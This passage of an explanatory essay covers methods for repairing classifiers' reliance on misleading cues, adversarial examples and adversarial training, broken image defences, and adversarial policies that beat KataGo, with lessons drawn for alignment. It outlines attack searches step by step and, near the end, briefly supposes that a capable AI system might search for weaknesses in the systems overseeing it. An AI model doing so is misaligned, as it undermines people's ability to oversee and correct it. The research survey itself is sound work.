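Sagawa and colleagues used standard methods to train a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on the Waterbirds dataset. Its average accuracy was 97.0% on new pictures with the same mix of groups, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it classified worst, was only 63.7%. Rare groups barely affect the average. For example, pictures of waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a classifier could get every one of them wrong and still average nearly 99%.

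High average accuracy can also hide a drop in worst-group accuracy. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small random samples of Waterbirds. Average accuracy stayed high even with very little data, while worst-group accuracy fell substantially.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss on a picture is a number that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. Sagawa's team used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead:

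minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In practice the algorithm keeps a second set of numbers, the group weights, which add up to 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a training picture and compute the loss on it.
2. Multiply the weight of that picture's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the group weights so that they add up to 1 again.
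3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the picture, with a step in proportion to the group's weight.

If η is 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22, and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. Groups the network does badly on therefore gain influence until it improves on them.

The method's first results were disappointing because a large network can fit every training picture, including all 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, which leaves little to minimise. Worst-group accuracy on the bird test pictures was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training under the same settings. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue is gender, both methods scored 41.1%.

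Two changes made group DRO work. The first was a penalty on large network weights, 10,000 times stronger than usual on Waterbirds, which stopped the network from fitting every training picture. Worst-group accuracy then reached 84.6%. With the same penalty, ordinary training fell to 21.3%, because it kept the average up by doing worse on the rare groups. The second change added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant. This term compensates for the tendency of small groups to do worse on new pictures than in training. With C = 2, it adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%.

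After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group and 93.5% on average. Compared with ordinary training, it gained 27.7 points on the worst group and lost 3.5 points on average.

### Retraining the last layer

A much cheaper repair gives similar results. The last layer of a classifier takes the features that the earlier layers compute from a picture and combines them into an answer by weighted sums. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only these final weights:

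1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the others.
3. Take a small set of pictures with known groups. Keep everything from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

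On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The score for ordinary training depends heavily on the settings, so the 74.9% baseline differs from Sagawa's. The table gives the worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues report on Waterbirds and three other tasks.

| Task | Misleading cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
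|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA: blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI: whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments: toxic comments | Mentions of demographic groups | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Both repairs work less well on the two language tasks, where the worst group still has an error rate of 22% or more.

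The success on Waterbirds suggests that the network had already learned to recognise the birds, since its earlier layers stayed the same. Kirichenko's team checked this by testing ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the usual pictures scored 93.7% on the grey ones. Another network, trained on data in which the background always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the usual pictures but 94% on the grey ones. A network trained only on grey pictures scored only slightly higher on them, at 95.5%. The ordinary networks could tell the birds apart, but they gave the background too much weight in the final answer.

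This is encouraging for iterative fixing, because changing how a network weighs its features is far easier than teaching it a feature it lacks. These networks had already trained on ImageNet and could have learned about birds there, so the researchers ran a similar experiment without pretraining. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half, which served as the misleading cue, and a harder image below it. When the cue matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder feature almost completely. When the cue always matched, this still worked if the lower image was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. So a network may fail to learn the intended feature well if a much simpler cue always matches the label in training.

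In the same paper, the repair carried over to new kinds of background but did little about other changes. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet classifier on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds. The classifier got better at recognising objects on swapped backgrounds and on backgrounds made from paintings, which the refitting had not used. It improved only slightly on the renditions in ImageNet-R, where the background is not the main difference.

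Refitting the last layer is sometimes not enough to correct a network's reliance even on the targeted cue. For example, ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Refitting the last layer on pictures without the usual textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

### What developers must know in advance

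Group DRO requires developers to label the background of every Waterbirds training picture, while the last-layer repair requires such labels only on a small set. Both methods depend on someone first noticing that backgrounds matter. Both teams also chose their settings using validation data that contained plenty of pictures from the rare groups, and Sagawa's team acknowledges that this choice would be harder and noisier without them.

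Group DRO can provide most of its benefit even with imperfect labels, so a developer's suspicion about the misleading cue only has to be roughly correct. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct label and 37.8% for ordinary training.

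In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested repairs under less favourable conditions, with little training data, a very strong misleading cue, and the same cue left in the validation data. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. One of these, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes small changes to pictures that would flip the network's answer and adds the altered pictures to the training data. It was the only one of the five methods that did not need group labels. The researchers ran each of the other four twice, once with true labels and once with labels from a tool that sorts pictures by which regions influenced the network's decision.

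The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This ranking deserves some caution, because Bender is one of that method's developers and the study applied group DRO to networks that were already biased rather than from the start of training, as is usual. Delzer and Bender also describe practical obstacles that depend less on the ranking. The automatic labelling tool struggled when the features were complex or the rare groups were very small. There were also too few examples from rare groups to choose settings reliably. If a validation set contains five waterbirds on land, one picture changes the measured accuracy on that group by 20 percentage points.

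Researchers have made some progress in finding misleading cues in text automatically. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose patterns that a text classifier might be using, such as a negation word, and write each one as a short test a computer could run. They kept the patterns that were statistically linked to a label, then edited texts to remove each pattern without changing the meaning and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. They used the confirmed patterns to define the groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, this matched the 70.1% that Kirichenko's team had achieved with human labels.

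This removes much of the labelling work, though the method can find only patterns that the language model proposes. It may also be useful for alignment. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages to RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for reward models, which score outputs during a language model's training, and found misleading patterns there too.

### Several cues at once

Waterbirds has one planted cue, whereas ordinary photographs contain many. To study this, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars, and both the background and a second object in the scene are misleading cues. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on another, both on UrbanCars and on ImageNet. The title refers to an arcade game in which players hit toy moles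 while others keep popping up.

Results on UrbanCars show how much harder two misleading cues are to handle than one. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 97.6% accuracy but reached only 28.4% on its worst group. Group DRO averaged 91.6% and raised worst-group accuracy to 75.2%, which still left about a quarter of that group misclassified.

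In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to show how the Whac-A-Mole effect can arise. Each source of evidence agrees with the correct label in some share p of the training examples, and a trained classifier gives it a strength of ln(p/(1 − p)). The classifier answers correctly when the total strength of the evidence for the right answer exceeds that of the evidence for the wrong one. Training on edited pictures in which a cue varies at random removes that cue from this comparison.

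Suppose the car itself indicates the right label in 90% of training pictures, because some cars are hard to classify, and the background and the second object each do so in 95%. The car then has a strength of 2.20, and the background and the second object each have a strength of 2.94. The table shows the totals for pictures in which the car is clear.

| Picture | No repair | Background repaired | Both cues repaired |
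|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues point to the right answer | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Both cues mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Before the repair, the classifier fails only when both cues mislead. After developers repair the background, it also fails when only the object misleads, because the background had been cancelling out the object on those pictures. The object's strength stays at 2.94 throughout, so a new failure like this can occur without the network relying more on the remaining cue. Li's team describes the effect as increased reliance, but the network may only have lost a cue that happened to offset the other.

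The model gives some support to iterative fixing. Alavi proves that, in this model, repairing more cues never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy for particular groups along the way. Developers can start with the strongest cue and stop once the intended evidence outweighs all the remaining cues together. The proof covers simple linear classifiers whose cues vary independently, but Alavi also saw the predicted pattern in deep networks trained on pictures with several planted cues.

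But developers have to find the cues first. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), the usual evaluations check whether a model avoids specific known shortcuts, and removing those can push a model towards others that nobody has identified. In the example above, a team that tested only for background errors would see all its scores improve or stay above zero and miss the new failures.

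Some methods handle several cues. Li's team reports that its method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces multiple shortcuts without the Whac-A-Mole effect. Alavi's method looks for candidate cues in the model's mistakes, edits pictures to change those cues and retrains the model on the edited pictures. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it beat methods that use group labels when it had a library of the exact edits used to make each test set. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six tests but did worse than with the exact edits.

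An automatic editor may damage the bird when it replaces the background. In a simulation with otherwise perfect training data, one faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted that example. Penalizing large weights made the classifier somewhat more tolerant of such errors.

### X-rays from other hospitals

When researchers plant misleading cues in images, they usually test repairs on more images made the same way. But a medical system may have to work in a hospital whose patients differ from those in its training data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether repairs still work under those conditions. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering several medical findings and several methods for removing misleading cues.

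Yang and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease also pick up misleading cues, namely patients' age, race and sex. They showed this by freezing a network's features and training a new last layer to predict, for example, a patient's race from them. Models whose features contained more demographic information tended to have a larger fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model misses a disease. For an enlarged heart, ordinary models had a gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over.

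On new X-rays from Boston, group DRO and a method that strips demographic information from the features could close the gap while keeping overall accuracy about the same. Closing it sometimes made the models worse in other ways. For example, when the task was to recognise that a patient had no disease, the reliability of the fairer models' probabilities varied more across groups.

The team then tested the models on X-ray collections from other places that differed from the Boston one in many ways. About 40% of the Boston images showed no disease, compared with 10% of those from Stanford, and more than a fifth of the patients in a collection from Hanoi were under 18. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as consistently.

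Yang's team checked whether models with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere, for 16 combinations of finding and patient group. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere very well. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

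In about half the cases, a small gap in Boston was weak evidence of a small gap at other hospitals, or was associated with a larger one. The correlations compare many models and do not track one model before and after its repair, so they do not show that the repairs made half the models less fair at new sites. But a developer who approved a model for general use after seeing a repair close the gap would often have had too little evidence.

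The amount of demographic information in a model's features was a better guide to its fairness in new places, and the models with the least were often the fairest. This supports the emphasis on causes in Anthropic's version of the repair loop. A developer can close a fairness gap in one hospital by balancing errors for its patients while the network still uses their age or race, but that balance may not hold for different patients.

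### Training on many cues at once

Developers could avoid some of these problems if models learned to resist misleading cues in general. A different team, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. A model might say that it is raining because somebody in the picture has an umbrella, for example, even though the sun is visible. The team collected 124 such cues in four stages:

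1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 of these errors as likely results of a misleading cue. Human reviewers agreed on 194.
3. For each of the 194 questions, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same in all of them.
4. The researchers kept the 124 questions on which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the cue was present.

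All 15 models in the study scored below chance (40.7%) on the 124 original pictures. The best score was 37.9%, and GPT-4o scored 15.3%. On ordinary questions from the same tests, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

The way the researchers chose the questions explains much of these low scores. Every original picture is in the set because GPT-4o got it wrong, so GPT-4o would have scored zero if it always repeated its answers. Other models often make similar mistakes, so the selection probably lowered their scores too. ImageNet-A has the same problem. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on the generated pictures with cues, which the researchers had not chosen individually for its errors. The final stage of selection still favoured cues that fooled at least one of the three models, so even this figure does not show how often cues mislead a model in normal use.

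The 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do much better. Among those tested, larger size did not guarantee a higher score. Meta's Llama 3.2 scored 31.5% on the original pictures with 90 billion parameters and 37.9% with 11 billion. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey of research on language models, that larger models were no less prone to shortcuts and were sometimes more so.

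Yang and colleagues' more important result came from training two models on a random subset of the cues and testing them on about 25 others. The table gives averages over five such random splits. Accuracy on unseen cues was measured on original pictures.

| Further training | Qwen, unseen cues | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama, unseen cues | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
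| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original pictures with cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Training on roughly 1,000 generated pictures, which took about three hours on one processor, more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on cues it had not trained on. Instructions that warned the model about misleading cues had raised its accuracy on the full set of original pictures only to 51.6%. Judged by held-out failures, the training was a general repair, far broader than teaching a classifier to ignore backgrounds. Variety seems to have been important, since accuracy on unseen cues rose as the researchers included more kinds of cue in the training set. Developers who find a run of different failures may therefore do better to train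 on all of them together than to repair each one separately.

It is less clear what the models learned. Yang's team suggests that they learned to pay attention to the whole scene. But the answer that the cue suggested was wrong in every training picture with a cue, so a model could have learned to avoid the most obvious answer. That would help with unseen cues but cause mistakes on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The 14-point fall in Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions fits both this explanation and the researchers' view that models need some of their shortcuts to do well. Testing the trained models on the generated pictures without cues would help to show which they learned, since a model that understood the scene should still do well on them.

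Training on generated pictures would do more harm than good in most ordinary use. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 43.2 points on questions with misleading cues but lowered it by 14.0 points on ordinary ones, so it would give more correct answers overall only if at least about a quarter of the questions had such cues. Human reviewers confirmed a cue behind GPT-4o's error in only 194 of the 55,911 original questions, or about one in 290. The training could still be worthwhile if errors caused by misleading cues were much more harmful than other errors. Mixing in ordinary questions halved Qwen's loss but also reduced its gain by almost a third. Training on the original pictures alone did not lower Qwen's accuracy on ordinary questions, but it raised accuracy on unseen cues by only about 10 points.

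## Failures that an opponent searches for

Misleading cues and unfamiliar photographs cause accidental mistakes. A system is harder to fix when an opponent can study the repaired version and search for inputs that still make it fail. Image classifiers have faced such opponents for more than a decade, and tiny deliberate changes to a picture can make them give wrong answers. Go programs far stronger than any human player have also lost to opponents that an amateur could beat.

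### Tiny changes to images

In 2013, researchers found that a change too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a photograph. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, shows an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers. A network correctly labels a picture of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a nearly invisible change, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

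Researchers usually study bounded changes, which stay within a fixed limit. A CIFAR-10 picture is made up of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of 1,024 pixels on a scale from 0 to 255. In the standard version of the problem, an attacker may change all of these numbers, but none by more than 8. The attack succeeds if the network then gives the wrong label.

Such small changes can have a large effect because they add up. Imagine a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is high enough. If all the weights are the same size and someone moves each number up or down by 8 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 55 times the effect of a single change (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). An attacker who knows the weights can move each number in the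 direction that lowers the total, so the total falls by 3,072 times the effect of a single change. That is about 55 times as far as typical random noise of the same strength would move it. Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can calculate which direction to move each number in much the same way.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the aim as a formula:

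minimise over θ: the average over training pictures of (the largest loss that any allowed change can cause)

As before, θ stands for the network's weights. The formula resembles the one for group DRO, but the worst case now covers every allowed change to each picture, where Waterbirds had only four groups. Nobody can check all those changes, so the algorithm searches for a bad one and then trains on it:

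1. Start with a small random change to the picture.
2. Calculate, for each of its numbers, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any number is now more than 8 away from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken ten steps.
6. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture, using the original label.

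The search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It also gives no guarantee, because a better search might find a worse change.

RobustBench, the standard public leaderboard, measures robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a set of four automated attacks, and lowers a model's score if somebody finds a stronger attack. An ordinary network on the leaderboard gets 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right and 0% of attacked ones. The table shows how the best robust accuracy has risen, by the year each model's paper appeared.

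| Year | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The record rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. Bartoldson's team set the 2024 record, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that model first. Another model had seemed to do better, at 75.3%, until a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1%.

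The repair also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary model scores 99.50%, so the robust models make almost 13 times as many mistakes. Part of this difference comes from comparing older network designs with the best one available. But when Bunzel compared all the defended models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the defended models were still 7.6 points less accurate on average. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary one by 21 points.

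### Defences that did not last

Many other defences have looked good until someone designed an attack specifically for them. A recent example is "ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 method that gives the network several noisy copies of each picture at different resolutions and combines the answers from several of its layers. Without adversarial training, it achieved a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, not far below the record.

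Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that the method mostly hid the network's errors from the search. The added noise and the rule for combining layers made it hard to calculate which changes would increase the loss. A longer search lowered accuracy to 54%. The researchers then searched on a copy of the network that replaced the combining rule with a simple average, and tested the altered pictures on the original, which lowered accuracy to 33%. Averaging the calculation over many samples of the noise lowered it to 27%, and further standard adjustments lowered it to 11%.

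The defence had seemed credible partly because attacks on it produced patterns that resembled the attacker's target class, as attacks on robust networks do, but this indirect sign was misleading. Evaluations of defences can be wrong too. The evaluation in an earlier version of the report by Zhang's team had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the limit, and one of the defence's inventors found it.

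Carlini, who worked with Zhang on that evaluation, gives a simpler example in his talk. A defence published at a leading security conference was 92% accurate on ordinary pictures, and its accuracy appeared to rise to 100% when its inventors attacked it. Carlini reasoned that if the attack made the network more accurate, the opposite attack should make it less accurate. He reversed the attack by changing one character in the code, and the accuracy fell to 5%.

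Zhang and colleagues write that every defence tested only by experiment has eventually failed in this way, except those based on adversarial training. Some other methods come with a mathematical proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, but they lose a lot of accuracy. One such network on RobustBench gets only 45% of unaltered pictures right, and its proven robust accuracy is 32%.

### The limits of more data

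Bartoldson's team tried to work out how far adversarial training could go with more resources. They trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures of varying quality. The loss on attacked pictures followed a formula like this one:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their results, and some depend on picture quality. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% with training pictures of perfect quality.

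Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even getting close to that level would take about 10^30 calculations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Their record-setting model used a little over 10^21. The estimate may well be wrong because it extrapolates so far beyond the data. It also assumes that the training method stays the same, and the researchers call for more efficient methods.

They also investigated why accuracy should level off. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best model got wrong, as did GPT-4. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. In some cases the people and the network gave the same wrong label. If people could correctly classify every attacked picture that the model got right, their average accuracy on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit.

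Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from the test, because an attack within the allowed limit can change what a picture shows. But removing the 727 pictures raises the model's accuracy to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The comparison also somewhat favors people, because the attacks targeted only the model.

More training data also helps only slowly against alterations that people can see. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on altered pictures, including some overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The share of correct answers that an alteration turned into mistakes fell by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training data. By their formula, that share would be about 36% for a model trained on 1.2 million images and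 still 23% for one trained on 22 billion. It fell by more, 13.4 points, with a tenfold increase in model size. The choice of images mattered as well. The best model, trained on a carefully selected collection, slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as much data.

Zimmerli's team also retrained a ResNet-50 on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns to check whether this would reduce held-out failures. The improvement carried over to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

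### Why robust rules can be harder to learn

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) offers an explanation of why robustness needs so much data. It proves that, for some problems, a network can easily learn to classify accurately but needs an enormous amount of data to do so robustly, even though a perfect robust rule exists.

Suppose every example has 23 features. The first 22 are large, each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. A network can classify every ordinary example correctly using the last feature alone, but an attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change.

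To resist the attack, the network has to learn the rule for the other 22 features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. Because the rule is arbitrary, the labels of some combinations don't help predict the labels of the rest. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, covers at most 1.2% of the combinations. On average over all possible rules, robust accuracy would therefore be at most 50.6%, hardly better than guessing. Each additional large feature doubles the data needed.

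Real pictures are much more regular than this, but Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in them. They reduced CIFAR-10 pictures to patterns so faint that a small change could erase them. Networks could still classify the pictures well, but a robust network cannot rely on such faint patterns and has to learn something harder. More training data reliably improved robustness on three standard datasets.

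### Lessons for alignment researchers

Carlini presents this history to alignment researchers as a warning. He says his field wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. That is harsh, given the rise from 0% to 74%, but he is concerned because the problem should have been unusually easy to study. Everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake, an attack uses the same calculations as ordinary training, and he says he can find out in two days whether an image defence works.

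In alignment, nobody has a formula for whether an AI system's conduct is harmful, so researchers can't simply have a computer search for the worst case. Carlini expects them to propose many defences without being able to tell which ones work. He grants that language models might be easier to defend, since text can be changed in far fewer ways than an image, but he thinks it would be harder to know whether a defence had worked. He mainly advises researchers to choose alignment problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

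He also thinks that searching for the worst case is useful even if no attacker exists. If someone tries to cause a failure and can't, the failure is very unlikely to happen by chance. But a failure that an attacker can cause may still be too rare to matter in ordinary use.

In the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Carlini and colleagues extend the argument to general-purpose AI models. They argue that adversarial problems in these models are less clearly defined than the one with images and harder to solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress.

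Rando and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that this may be generally true but think it mostly reflects better behaviour in typical cases, with little improvement in the worst ones. Another is that companies can make failures rare enough by combining several safeguards. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but say it also makes a system harder for outsiders to test. A third is that the field looks less successful now because it moved from toy problems to real ones. The paper recommends that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, precisely defined problems, where they can at least measure progress.

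### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go should be a favourable case for robustness. The best programs are far better than people, the rules limit what an opponent can do, and the programs train by playing against themselves. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits. By one estimate, 64 visits per move are enough to make KataGo better than any human.

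In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass its turn, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

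The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired version. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it lost the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, when KataGo can take more than an hour per move. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

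The attacker was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs. But an expert player on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. People have since used the same strategy against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang's team then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same strategy.

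*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how often the attackers won.

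| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any training against the ring attack | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, trained on ring positions, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
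| KataGo after nine rounds | From the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table exploit rings of stones. The rings differ in size, position and what the attacker builds inside them, but people find every version about equally easy to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

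KataGo's developer had suggested that networks of the older type learn to judge groups of stones from small neighbourhoods, a method that breaks down on large rings. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the older design cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is responsible, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exposes its mistakes.

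Training on ring positions stopped the known attacker but not a retrained one that used the same basic idea. Nine rounds of training did more. A new attacker then won most games when the defended program searched little, but only 4% when it searched 4,096 visits. The attacker from the final round still won 42% when the program searched far more. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a way to generate many different attacks with less computing power might eventually make a Go program robust.

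### Why an opponent changes the problem

In ordinary use, a system fails only as often as it receives inputs that cause failures. Suppose it fails on one input in a billion. Over a million randomly chosen inputs, the chance of even one failure is about 0.1%. But an opponent who finds one of the bad inputs can use it every time. The risk from an opponent therefore depends on whether any bad input exists and how much effort it takes to find, and hardly at all on the system's average accuracy.

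A developer who removes 99% of the bad inputs has made ordinary use 100 times safer, but an opponent needs only one of the remaining ones. KataGo's developers could train it against known attacks, but each new attacker could then train against the latest version. Anthropic's repair loop faces a similar difficulty if the audits look only for known kinds of misconduct.

### Two readings for alignment

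One reading is that these failures show what networks have actually learned. KataGo seemed to understand when a group of stones was safe, and its judgement was excellent in almost every position that arises between good players. Yet even after training on many examples of rings, it had not learned a rule about them that human beginners pick up easily. The image networks' reliance on faint patterns is similar. On this view, an AI system's good behaviour could also come from an unintended rule, however well the system does in ordinary tests.

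The evidence for this from images is less clear than the evidence from Go. A faint pattern that predicts the right label is a real feature of the pictures, and using it causes a network no mistakes until somebody alters the pattern. KataGo, by contrast, blunders in legal positions where nobody has altered its input.

The other reading is that failures that take an enormous search to find may never matter, because ordinary use contains no opponent searching for them. People may have similar weaknesses. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which altered pictures fooled people who had only a short time to look. In other experiments, pictures designed to fool a robust network fooled people even with extra time, and more often than pictures designed to fool an ordinary network. This suggests that adversarial training makes a network's mistakes more like human ones, which is some evidence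 that it fixes more than the network's weakness to the particular attacks used in training. The comparison with people doesn't apply to KataGo, which makes mistakes with rings that amateurs avoid.

The absence of an opponent is less reassuring if one could appear later, and a capable AI system might itself search for weaknesses in the systems that oversee it. Even without an opponent, rare failures are hard to fix by iteration. Professional players and many enthusiasts used KataGo for about three years, and Wang's team knows of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their program found it. Its rarity protected ordinary users, but it also meant that KataGo's developers had no failure to observe and repair.

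## Robotaxis that pass stopped school buses

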